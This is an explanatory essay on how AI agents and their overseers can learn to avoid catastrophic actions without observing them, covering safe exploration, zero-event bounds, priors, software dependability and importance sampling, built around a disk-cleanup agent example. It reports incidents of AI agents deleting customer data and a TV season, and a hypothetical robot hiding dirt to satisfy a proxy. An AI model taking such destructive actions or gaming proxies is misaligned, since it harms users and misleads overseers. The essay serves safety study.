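# Learning to avoid catastrophic AI behavior without ever observing the catastrophe

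## The problem and the basic ideas

Most machine-learning systems improve by making mistakes. A program learning a video game loses thousands of times, and after each loss its training makes the moves that led there a little less likely. This method is unusable where a single mistake would be catastrophic. No hospital will let a surgical robot learn by killing patients, and no company will let an AI agent learn by erasing its customer records. Researchers in AI safety therefore ask whether an agent, or the people overseeing it, can learn which actions are dangerous from other data. Such data could include logs of safer behavior, people's judgements about acts that nobody carried out, written descriptions, replays of old situations with a new system, and less serious failures. Some of the techniques come from statisticians, who have long used records of one medical treatment rule or advertising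 system to estimate how well a different one would do.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In this field, a catastrophe is an outcome so bad and so hard to repair that it must not happen even once. The harm need not be as large as the word suggests, because the definition depends on whether it can be repaired. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) applies the term to any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors and robotic vehicle crashes as well as bioterrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Merely poor actions, such as driving too slowly, are tolerable while the car learns, but hitting pedestrians is not.

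Smaller events of this kind already occur. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reported that Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, lost three months of customer data in nine seconds. Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, while people online blamed Crane. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* describes an agent that deleted a full season of *The Challenge*, along with "hundreds of days" of production work. Both are enacted failures, meaning that they happened in the world rather than being imagined, judged or simulated. Such a deletion is also a catastrophe if no other copy exists, because the loss is then irreparable, but the same command is only a nuisance on a server with a second backup.

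### Why trial and error cannot be the teacher

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to get more reward. Model-free agents learn which actions bring reward without building a model of how their surroundings work. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue that a model-free agent with no prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one, so it must cause at least one catastrophe before it learns.

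An agent that learns from its own catastrophes may have to cause many of them. Saunders and colleagues trained agents on the Atari game Pong and, as a harmless stand-in, defined a catastrophe as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen. A human first blocked every such move. Then the blocking stopped, and the agent instead received a penalty for each catastrophe that was larger than anything it could win in a game. It mostly stayed away from the bottom, but its rate of catastrophes settled at a low level above zero. To find out why, the researchers measured how often an agent that was still under blocking attempted the forbidden move, which was about 0.012 times per game. Removing the randomness from its choices did not lower the rate (0.079), switching off further learning cut it to 0.003, and doing both brought it to zero. The likely cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural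 network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience, so the agent had to repeat the mistake occasionally to relearn to avoid it. This finding concerns small networks from 2017 and may not carry over to other systems, but an agent that learns only from its own catastrophes must still cause at least one.

Learning theorists have mostly assumed that the difficulty doesn't arise. They usually measure an agent by its regret, the gap between the reward it received and the reward a good policy would have received, and require the average regret per step to shrink to zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million steps and 10,000 in its first hundred million meets that standard, because its average falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 even though the number of mistakes keeps rising. A low average doesn't help if one of those mistakes is a catastrophe. Plaut and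 colleagues therefore replaced the sum of rewards with the product, over all steps, of the probability of avoiding catastrophe at each step given that none has happened before. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each of 10,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe.

Another common assumption is that the agent can get from any situation to any other, so nothing it does is final. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that real danger cannot exist in such a world. Dropping the assumption is not enough to fix the theory. Under some definitions of eventual optimality, an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from inside the trap. Cohen and colleagues also proved, under a mild assumption about the environment, that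 an agent that explores enough to become optimal everywhere ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

### The problem as researchers put it in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known early statement of the problem. It describes five research problems concerning accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. One of the five is safe exploration. An agent explores when it takes an action that does not look best given what it currently knows, in order to learn from the result. In the paper's example, an imaginary office-cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

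Standard exploration methods do not distinguish between the two experiments. One method picks a random action some of the time. Another treats every untried action as promising until experience shows otherwise, which is dangerous when the action involves an outlet. People, however, can tell such cases apart with very little prior knowledge. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and asks, "should I buy a tiger, or buy a book about tigers?"

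A book can warn readers about tigers because other people have met tigers and written down what happened. No such record exists for a catastrophe that has never occurred. People can still recognize some dangers without one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of chemists, who know to avoid certain chemicals that no human has ever been exposed to because they understand related substances. This only works if the danger resembles something already understood. Amodei and colleagues built the same condition into their proposed tests, which were toy environments where catastrophes follow enough of a pattern for a clever agent to predict them. They worried that the catastrophes might instead be idiosyncratic, so that an agent would learn little beyond the quirks of the test.

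One alternative is to write the prohibitions by hand. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it comes too close to the ground, and this works well when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. Amodei and colleagues doubted that it would work for an agent running a power grid, where many things can go wrong and nobody knows all of them. The remedies they surveyed included learning from expert demonstrations, exploring in simulation, staying within a region already known to be safe, and having a person check doubtful actions. All of these use information from sources other than the agent's own disasters.

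### A running example and its terms

Suppose a company has an AI agent that responds to "disk nearly full" alerts from its servers. The agent can archive old files (A), ask a human (B), or delete the oldest storage volume (C). Archiving and asking never destroy a backup. Deleting usually frees the space harmlessly, but once in 1,000 uses it destroys the company's only backup, which is the catastrophe in this example.

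The *context* is the information the agent has when it decides, such as the text of the alert and the ages of the volumes. The *outcome* is what follows from the action, which in this example is whether the backup survives. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. "Archive nine times in ten, otherwise ask" is a policy, and so is a trained neural network that assigns probabilities to actions, even if nobody could write down its rule. The same terms apply to ordinary software. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, use them for a streaming service's home page, where the context is a user at a certain time of day, the action is the playlist or podcast on display, and the outcome is whether the user plays it.

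The *behavior policy* is the policy that produced the logged data (Douglas and colleagues call it the logging policy). The *target policy* is the one whose risk people want to know before using it. The *propensity* is the probability that the behavior policy would choose the logged action in its context. Engineers who randomized the choices themselves know the propensities exactly. Hospital records don't include the probability that a doctor would prescribe a given drug, so analysts have to estimate it.

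The company in the example is considering a target policy that deletes the oldest volume (action C) in 10% of alerts. C destroys the backup with probability 0.001, so the policy's true risk is 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or one catastrophe in 10,000 alerts. The company could have either of two logs, each covering 100,000 alerts and generated by a different behavior policy.

| | Share of alerts answered with C | Uses of C in 100,000 alerts | Backups destroyed |
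|---|---|---|---|
| Log 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Log 2 | 0.1% | 100 | 0 |
| Target policy (not yet in use) | 10% | 10,000 expected | 10 expected |

Nobody at the company knows the figure of one in 1,000. The example specifies it so that we can compare estimates with the true value. The example also simplifies the problem by treating each alert as an independent decision, a set-up known as a contextual bandit. An agent working through a long task makes many decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next.

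Each alert has three possible outcomes, one for each action, but the log records only the outcome of the action the agent took. The others are *counterfactual outcomes*. In the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Hernán and Robins illustrate the idea with two patients who receive heart transplants. Zeus dies within five days, and Hera lives. Suppose we somehow knew that both would have survived without the operation. Then the transplant killed Zeus and made no difference to Hera's survival. In practice we can't know this, because we can't observe the same patient both with and without a transplant.

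Data can sometimes be used to estimate the average outcome of an action across a population even when the effect on any one member cannot be determined, and methods that work from logs depend on this. But an average can hide effects on individuals. In the textbook's imaginary family of 20, ten would die if everyone had a transplant and ten would die if no one did, so the average effect is zero, even though the transplant determines whether 12 of them live or die.

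### Logged, counterfactual and proxy data

Three kinds of data might substitute for observations of the catastrophe. Logged data are records of contexts, actions and outcomes under some behavior policy, like the two logs above. Their usefulness depends heavily on that policy. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, Douglas and colleagues evaluated a target policy that chose among the ten best. A thousand records from a behavior policy that favored promising items were as informative as 100,000 from one that chose uniformly at random.

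Counterfactual data describe what would have happened under an action that nobody took. An engineer might read an alert that the agent handled by archiving, look up what the oldest volume contained, and judge whether deleting it would have destroyed the backup. Someone could also run the deletion on a disposable copy of the server. Neither method puts the real backup at risk, but the accuracy of the answer depends on the engineer's knowledge or the copy's fidelity. An engineer who does not know that the volume is the last backup will judge the deletion harmless.

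A proxy is an observable event or score that people use in place of the catastrophe because they think it predicts the catastrophe. For the disk agent, a natural choice would be a deletion that somebody had to reverse from a second copy, since the agent made the same mistake but the data could be recovered. Amodei and colleagues discussed proxies as a way to save effort. If a cleaning robot's real reward is a detailed human evaluation, the robot could learn that asking someone "is the room clean?" predicts the evaluation fairly well, and later that checking for visible dirt predicts it with even less effort. They added that the robot must also learn when a proxy is valid. If it sweeps the dirt under the rug, for example, the visible dirt is gone but the room is still dirty. A proxy for catastrophe is also harder to check, because the robot's overseers can occasionally order a full evaluation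 and compare it with the proxy, while people who have never seen the catastrophe have nothing to compare their proxy with.

### Estimating a risk, avoiding a risk, and who does either

Estimating how risky a given policy is and choosing actions that avoid the risk are different tasks, but they are easy to confuse. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) draws the general distinction between policy evaluation, which estimates the value of a fixed policy, and policy optimization, which searches for the policy with the highest value. Evaluation using data that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep the tasks separate by ranking a list of candidate policies fixed in advance, without searching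 for the best one.

An agent can avoid a catastrophe without anyone knowing how likely it is. In the example, an agent that never deletes a volume avoids the disaster whether or not anyone knows that the risk is one in 1,000, but it gives up the benefits of deletion. The company deciding whether to switch on the target policy does need to know the risk, or at least an upper limit on it, to weigh it against the benefit. It can never get that number from a single event. Plaut and colleagues observe that people see whether a catastrophe occurred but never see its probability, so a risky deletion that turned out well looks the same in the log as a safe one.

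An estimate also applies only to the evaluated policy. Alves and colleagues note that off-policy evaluation scores a fixed policy, while many of the systems people want to deploy keep learning, which changes their policy. They therefore use their estimates to screen candidates, but not as a guarantee of how those candidates will rank in use.

The learner may be the agent itself or the people overseeing it. Plaut and colleagues (2025) study the first case, in which the agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and so learns which action to take without trying the bad ones. In the scheme that Saunders and colleagues tested, much of the learning happens on the overseers' side. A person watches the agent and blocks each catastrophic action just before it happens. A separate classifier, the Blocker, learns from the record of what the person blocked and allowed, then takes over the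 watching. In Pong, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe, including those attempted by agents it had not been trained on. In the game Road Runner, where the ways to die are more varied, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

The Blocker learned from attempted catastrophes, so the agent still had to attempt them, though the attempts no longer had to succeed. Its training in Pong used 120 attempts. The agent made one every 166 observations, and the human spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, which comes to a little over four hours. Saunders and colleagues did the same calculation for an agent that had already learned to be careful and attempted a catastrophe once in 100,000 observations, and found that the human would have had to watch for 110 days.

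## What a record without catastrophes can show

If a company's agent has never destroyed a backup, its record puts an upper limit on the risk that it will. That limit is often much higher than people expect, and it applies only to actions the agent has taken many times.

### The rule of three

Suppose an action causes a catastrophe with probability *p* each time, and the outcome of one use does not affect the next. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* uses in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians set the 95% upper bound at the value of *p* for which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

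(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). For 100 clean trials, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%. The approximation is poorer for ten trials, where the exact bound is 26% and the rule gives 30%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule only for more than 30 trials in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Keyhole surgery was booming at the time, and surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. By the rule, a surgeon with 60 clean operations could still be injuring as many as one patient in 20.

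*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients, but the upper bound on its risk is still 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Doctors would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction before they could say, with 95% confidence, that the new agent is no worse.

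### The disk agent's clean log

The policy behind Log 2 deleted the oldest volume (action C) 100 times in 100,000 alerts and destroyed no backup. The rule of three gives very different bounds depending on whether we count alerts or deletions.

| Risk | Clean trials | 95% upper bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe per alert, old policy | 100,000 alerts | 0.003% | 0.0001% |
| Catastrophe per deletion | 100 deletions | 3% | 0.1% |
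| Catastrophe per alert, target policy | None of its own | 10% × 3% = 0.3% | 0.01% |

The target policy deletes in 10% of alerts, so its risk could be as high as 0.3% per alert, thirty times the true risk. Over 100,000 alerts, that would mean 300 lost backups instead of ten. The 100,000 alerts without a catastrophe give a much tighter bound of 0.003%, but only for the old policy. An engineer who applied that bound to the target policy would promise at most three catastrophes in 100,000 alerts, when the true expected number is ten. Log 1 has just as many alerts without a catastrophe, but it contains no deletions, so it provides no bound on how often deletions go wrong.

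The bound is loose because 100 clean deletions are unsurprising under a wide range of risks. At the true rate of one in 1,000, a run of 100 deletions is clean about 90% of the time. If the rate were ten times higher, the run would still be clean 37% of the time.

A longer record would help, but collecting it is dangerous. The company needs 3,000 deletions without losing a backup to bring the bound down to one in 1,000. Since that is the true rate, 3,000 deletions would destroy three backups on average, and only about one company in 20 would lose none. A company is likely to get a clean record only if the action's true risk is well below the level the company wants to demonstrate.

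All these figures also depend on the 100 logged deletions resembling the 10,000 that the target policy would make in the next 100,000 alerts. If the old policy deleted only volumes that had an obvious duplicate, the 100 logged deletions were trials of an easier task.

### What earlier knowledge adds

The rule of three uses only the number of clean trials. Bayesian statisticians also use a *prior*, a probability distribution describing what someone believed about *p* before seeing the data, and update it on the data to get a *posterior*. With a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, 95% of the posterior probability lies below about 3/(*n* + 1). This bound is almost the same as the one from the rule of three, but it tells most people what they want to know, which is how probable it is that the risk is below the bound.

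The close agreement is partly a coincidence that depends on the uniform prior. Winkler and colleagues tried other priors that statisticians also use to express ignorance, and the bound for the 167 patients ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. In most problems, the choice among such priors soon matters little as data accumulate, but a record with no events provides too little information for that. The uniform prior is also unrealistic, because it assigns a 50% probability to a new contrast agent harming more than half of the patients who receive it.

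Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend a prior that reflects real knowledge. In their example, an analyst expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that it is no more than five times as risky. This prior carries about as much information as 28 earlier patients. After the 167 clean cases, the bound falls to 0.11%, sixteen times lower than the bound from the rule of three. Almost all of the improvement comes from the belief that the new agent resembles the old one. That belief is reasonable for two contrast agents, but much harder to justify for an AI system that differs from anything people have used before.

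A high bound can also be the less cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening program that had already produced about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000, and using that figure gave Casey a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. A prior based on expert advice gave a lower false-positive rate and a 5.3% chance of disease. Overseers who inflate a safety monitor's false-alarm rate to be careful would likewise underestimate the danger and be too quick to dismiss the monitor's first real alarm.

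### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before it arose with AI agents. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

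Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period of perfect operation tells an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If the system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half, so a system that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 is only 9%. An observer needs 19 failure-free years to be 95% sure of one more. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

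A strong prior belief that a system is reliable shortens the test, but only by assuming most of the conclusion. In one example, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but the testers can run it for only a thousand. A thousand hours without failure would show that the system meets this requirement only if the testers more or less believed it did before the test.

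Finding and fixing faults has a similar limit. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each produced an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't simply add the hours without failure before a repair to those after it. The same caution applies to an AI agent's record before and after further training, since the training can also introduce faults.

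Littlewood and Strigini also considered a developer's track record. If a method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, and the observer again starts without an opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the new project is like the old ones and that the earlier products actually met the standard. Combining a good track record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but in their analysis the gain was far smaller than needed.

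Computing has since become much cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that engineers could now simulate far longer tests than before. The main doubt is then whether the simulator, and the program that marks each test as passed or failed, can be trusted. Even if a disk agent handles a billion simulated alerts without a catastrophe, the simulator may leave out whatever makes a real deletion go wrong. The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the kinds of evidence available, and how much testing people can pay for. Littlewood and Strigini rejected a common reading of their earlier paper as setting a fixed numerical limit.

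### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

Even a loose bound requires some trials of the action. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues use a small example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, to show that a learner facing untried actions needs further assumptions. The problem's premises are as follows.

1. An agent must choose between two actions and has tried neither.
2. One action leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). No later action leads out of either.
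3. Nothing that the agent knows or can observe before choosing depends on which action is which.
4. The agent's choice can depend only on what it knows, what it has observed, and chance.

If two worlds differ only in which action leads to Heaven, and the agent has the same information in each, it must choose Action 1 with the same probability in both. If that probability is 70%, the agent reaches Heaven 70% of the time in one world and 30% of the time in the other. No matter how well the agent reasons, no probability gets it to Heaven more than half the time in both worlds.

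Once in Hell, the agent learns which action was right but can no longer use that information. Avoiding every untried action doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then gives up Heaven too. Nor can the agent fall back on a third action it knows to be safe, because the premises rule out such knowledge of its environment.

People usually know something about a danger even when their records contain no example of it. The company in the running example has no record of deletions in Log 1, but its engineers know what deleting a volume does. Learning about untried dangers may therefore still be possible, but the argument shows that any method guaranteed to avoid them must rely on some assumption, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption.

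### Assumptions that escape it, and what they cost

The most common solution is to assume that the agent can recover from every error. Some theorists assume that someone periodically resets the agent to its starting point, which is realistic when the agent works on a disposable copy of a server. But Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet real-world situations that its training did not include, and nobody can reset those.

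Other work gives the agent prior knowledge. Some papers assume the agent knows from the start exactly which actions are catastrophic, so someone must already have identified them. Others assume it knows one completely safe policy and gets periodic resets. This assumes less, but people still have to establish that the policy is safe. If their only evidence is that it has never caused a disaster, the rule of three still limits what they can conclude. The assumption is much better supported if they understand why the policy is safe, for example because the agent has no permission to delete anything. The agent then loses any benefits outside that policy.

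A third option is for the agent to ask a mentor what to do. One correct answer is enough in the Heaven or Hell problem, but larger problems require many, and the mentor has to be available before the agent acts. Plaut and colleagues showed in 2024 that, without further assumptions, an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The guarantees in both papers compare the agent with its mentor, not with a perfect policy.

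To avoid asking about every situation, the agent must apply what it learned in one situation to others like it. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*. Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, and let π(*s*) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations *s* and *s*′, the assumption is that

|μ(*s*, π(*s*)) − μ(*s*, π(*s*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*s*, *s*′)

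The left side is the change in safety when the agent, in situation *s*, uses the mentor's advice for *s*′ instead of asking again. The constant *L* limits how fast that change can grow as the situations become less alike. In the paper's example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on two X-rays probably carry similar risks of cancer, so advice about one is useful for the other.

Catastrophes can easily violate this assumption. Two storage volumes may have the same size and owner and have been created within a day of each other, while only one of them has a second copy. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that software in general fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and that engineers cannot assume similar inputs produce similar results.

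Plaut and colleagues answer that if the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good description of the situation would treat spots on either side of the line as very different. Likewise, a good description of a volume would include the number of other copies. But whoever chooses that description must already know that the number of copies matters, which is a large part of knowing the danger. The agent in their proof needs only a perfect measure of how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about, not the full description. They acknowledge that this amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. They also proved that without local generalization even an agent with a mentor cannot reliably avoid catastrophe.

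People sometimes learn to avoid catastrophe from less serious harm instead of from a mentor. Plaut and colleagues mention someone who becomes careful about food after a bad but nonfatal case of food poisoning. Their model does not cover this kind of learning, which needs its own similarity assumption that the nonfatal case has the same causes as a fatal one.

### Records that only survivors keep

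The calculations so far assume that a catastrophe would have appeared in the record if it had happened. This assumption fails when the catastrophe also destroys the record, as it would if the disk agent kept its log on the volume it deletes. It also fails when people collect records only from survivors. Suppose a researcher asks 50 companies that still use the agent for their logs. If every company that lost its only backup has stopped using the agent, all 50 logs will be clean whatever the true risk. Thomas (2024) gives a similar example in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, in which a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, though it would be good evidence if the researcher had picked the ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100. The researcher studying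 the disk agent can avoid this bias by listing every company that installed it and finding out what happened to each one.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the whole human record has this defect, because nobody could be alive to find a human extinction event in their own past. They call this blind spot the anthropic shadow. In their simplest model, a disaster such as a supervolcanic eruption occurs in a given period with probability *P*, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. Given that people exist now, the probability that their past contains the disaster is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). With *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, this is one in eleven, so the true probability is 5.5 times what the survivors' history suggests. The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. They conclude that we should have no confidence in history as a guide to events that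 would certainly have killed everyone.

Thomas argues that this reasoning leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would predict, but their survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel. Suppose the geological record contains *k* eruptions. The probability that humanity survived all of them is *Q* to the power *k*, which does not depend on *P*. Once people have counted the eruptions, they learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from having survived them, so the observed frequency is a fair estimate. The factor of 5.5 correctly describes what survivors should expect to see if they already know *P*, but it is the wrong correction for survivors estimating *P* from what they see. Philosophers still dispute how people should reason from their own existence, but within this model Thomas's calculation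 seems right. The same reasoning applies to ordinary logs, where two cases are easy to confuse. A company learns something about its agent by finding its own log intact, but a researcher does not if they went looking for intact logs.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied the statistics of zero events to the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction had been as high as one in 14,000, our species would have had less than one chance in a million of lasting this long. Unlike Thomas, they thought survivorship might distort the estimate, so they modeled several ways in which a species could come to study its own past. In the simplest model, the distortion changed their bounds by less than a factor of two. It was severe only in models where a species takes a nearly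 fixed time to reach that stage, close to the full 200,000 years, and they considered those models implausible. Their bound does not cover nuclear war or engineered pandemics, because both dangers were absent for nearly all of that time.

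## Importance sampling from logs

Log 2 comes from a policy that deleted the oldest volume in one alert in 1,000, and the company wants to know the risk of a target policy that would delete it in one alert in ten. Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate that risk from the log. It gives a logged alert more weight if the target policy would take the logged action more often than the old policy did, and less weight if it would take that action less often. Statisticians first used the method to make simulations more efficient, a use that suits rare catastrophes much better than correcting logs does.

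### The estimator and its assumptions

Let *x* be the context of an alert, *a* the action that the agent took, and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the alert ended in a catastrophe and 0 if it did not. Write *b*(*a*|*x*) for the probability that the behavior policy takes action *a* in context *x*, and *t*(*a*|*x*) for the target policy's probability. The importance weight is the ratio of the two:

*w*(*x*, *a*) = *t*(*a*|*x*) / *b*(*a*|*x*)

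The estimated risk of the target policy is the average, over all *n* logged alerts, of the weight times the outcome:

estimate = (1/*n*) × [*w*(*x*₁, *a*₁) *y*₁ + … + *w*(*x*ₙ, *a*ₙ) *y*ₙ]

To see why this works, take a single context *x* and let *r*(*x*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* causes a catastrophe there. The old policy takes action *a* with probability *b*(*a*|*x*), so the expected value of weight times outcome is a sum over the actions:

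Σ *b*(*a*|*x*) × [*t*(*a*|*x*) / *b*(*a*|*x*)] × *r*(*x*, *a*) = Σ *t*(*a*|*x*) × *r*(*x*, *a*)

The old policy's probabilities cancel, and the right-hand side is the target policy's risk in that context. Averaging over contexts gives its overall risk. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning its average over possible logs equals the true risk. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016) point out in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* that the argument requires no assumptions about how outcomes depend on contexts and actions.

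Importance sampling requires positivity, meaning that the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take. It also requires correct propensities. If the engineers believe that the old policy deleted in 0.2% of alerts when it actually did so in 0.1%, they will halve the weight on every deletion and therefore the estimated risk. Finally, the method assumes that contexts will be as common, and actions as dangerous, in future as they were in the log.

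The last assumption is that nothing outside the recorded context influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives the example of doctors, whose records must contain all the information they used to choose a treatment. The assumption would fail if the old policy deleted only volumes labeled as having a duplicate and the log left out the label, and no weight computed from the log could correct for the omission.

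### Working through Log 2

The target policy deletes with probability 0.10 and the old policy did so with probability 0.001, so each logged deletion has a weight of 0.10/0.001 = 100. The other two actions never cause a catastrophe, so they add nothing to the sum. The estimate is therefore 100 times the number of backups destroyed, divided by 100,000 alerts, which means each destroyed backup adds 1 in 1,000 to the estimated risk.

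The true risk is 1 in 10,000. The table gives the possible results for a log with exactly 100 deletions.

| Backups destroyed in the log | Chance of such a log | Estimated risk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 | Misses the risk entirely |
| 1 | 9% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times too high |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 2 in 1,000 or more | At least 20 times too high |

These estimates average 1 in 10,000, as proved. But each one is a multiple of 1 in 1,000, so no single log of this kind can give the right answer. Log 2 contains no catastrophe, so the company's estimate from it is zero.

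An analyst would normally report a standard error with the estimate, to show how much it might vary from one log to another. The usual formula for its square is

(1/*n*²) × Σ *w*ᵢ² *y*ᵢ² − estimate²/*n*

When every *y* is zero, both terms are zero, so the company would report a risk of zero with a standard error of zero from 100,000 alerts. The rule of three, applied to the same log, gave an upper limit of 0.3% on the risk. The true standard error is about 0.0003, three times the risk the company is trying to measure. A log with one catastrophe is less misleading, because it gives an estimate of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.001.

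The standard error can mislead in less extreme cases too. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, studied the common practice of collecting data until the estimated variance falls below some tolerance. They proved that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably pass this test by a sample size that is the same for every problem, even though some problems need far more data. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, so the theorem shows a flaw in principle, but they also gave a practical example. When they estimated a quantity whose true value was 1, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million samples, but comparison with the true value showed that it was misleading about the error.

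### How long a log would have to be

Chatterjee and Diaconis also worked out how much data importance sampling needs to estimate the probability of a rare event. The amount generally depends on how the weights vary among the catastrophes, but every catastrophe in the disk example has the same weight. Their formula therefore reduces to the weight divided by the risk, or 100/0.0001 = 1,000,000 alerts. The old policy would cause one catastrophe on average in a log of that length, which is ten times as long as Log 2.

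A million alerts are only enough to estimate the risk's order of magnitude. When all the catastrophes have the same weight, the standard error as a fraction of the risk is about 1/√*m*, where *m* is the expected number of catastrophes in the log. For a standard error of 10%, *m* must be 100. The old policy would cause that many in about 100 million alerts and the target policy in about one million, so the company loses about 100 backups either way. Reweighting lets the company use data from a safer policy, but it doesn't reduce the number of catastrophes needed for a precise estimate.

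### Checking and taming the weights

Analysts often summarize a weighted log by its effective sample size:

(Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) explains that this number ranges from 1, when a single record has all the weight, to *n*, when all the weights are equal, and that it only approximates a more meaningful quantity that nobody can compute. Suppose the target policy divides its other alerts between archiving and asking in the same proportion as the old policy did. The weight on those actions is then 0.9/0.999, or about 0.9, and the effective sample size of Log 2 is about 9,250. But all the danger here comes from deletion, the one action with a large weight, and the log contains only 100 deletions, as many as the target policy would make in 1,000 alerts. The formula uses only the weights, not which actions are dangerous, so its result is about nine times too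 high.

Other checks miss the same problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis proposed checking the largest weight's share of the total, and suggested 1% as a possible threshold. In Log 2 the share is 0.1%, so the log passes. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a curve to the largest weights and treats estimates as unreliable when the curve's shape parameter, *k*, exceeds 0.7. A *k* that high is a sign that even larger weights are likely to turn up. The weights in Log 2 never exceed 100, so the danger there does not come from even larger weights.

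A common variant, the self-normalized estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*. It is slightly biased, but its estimate of a probability is always between 0 and 1. Suppose a log has only ten alerts, one of which is a deletion that destroys the backup. The ordinary estimate is 100/10, or 1,000%, while the self-normalized estimate is 100/(100 + 9 × 0.9), or about 92.5%. For Log 2, both estimates are zero because the numerator is zero.

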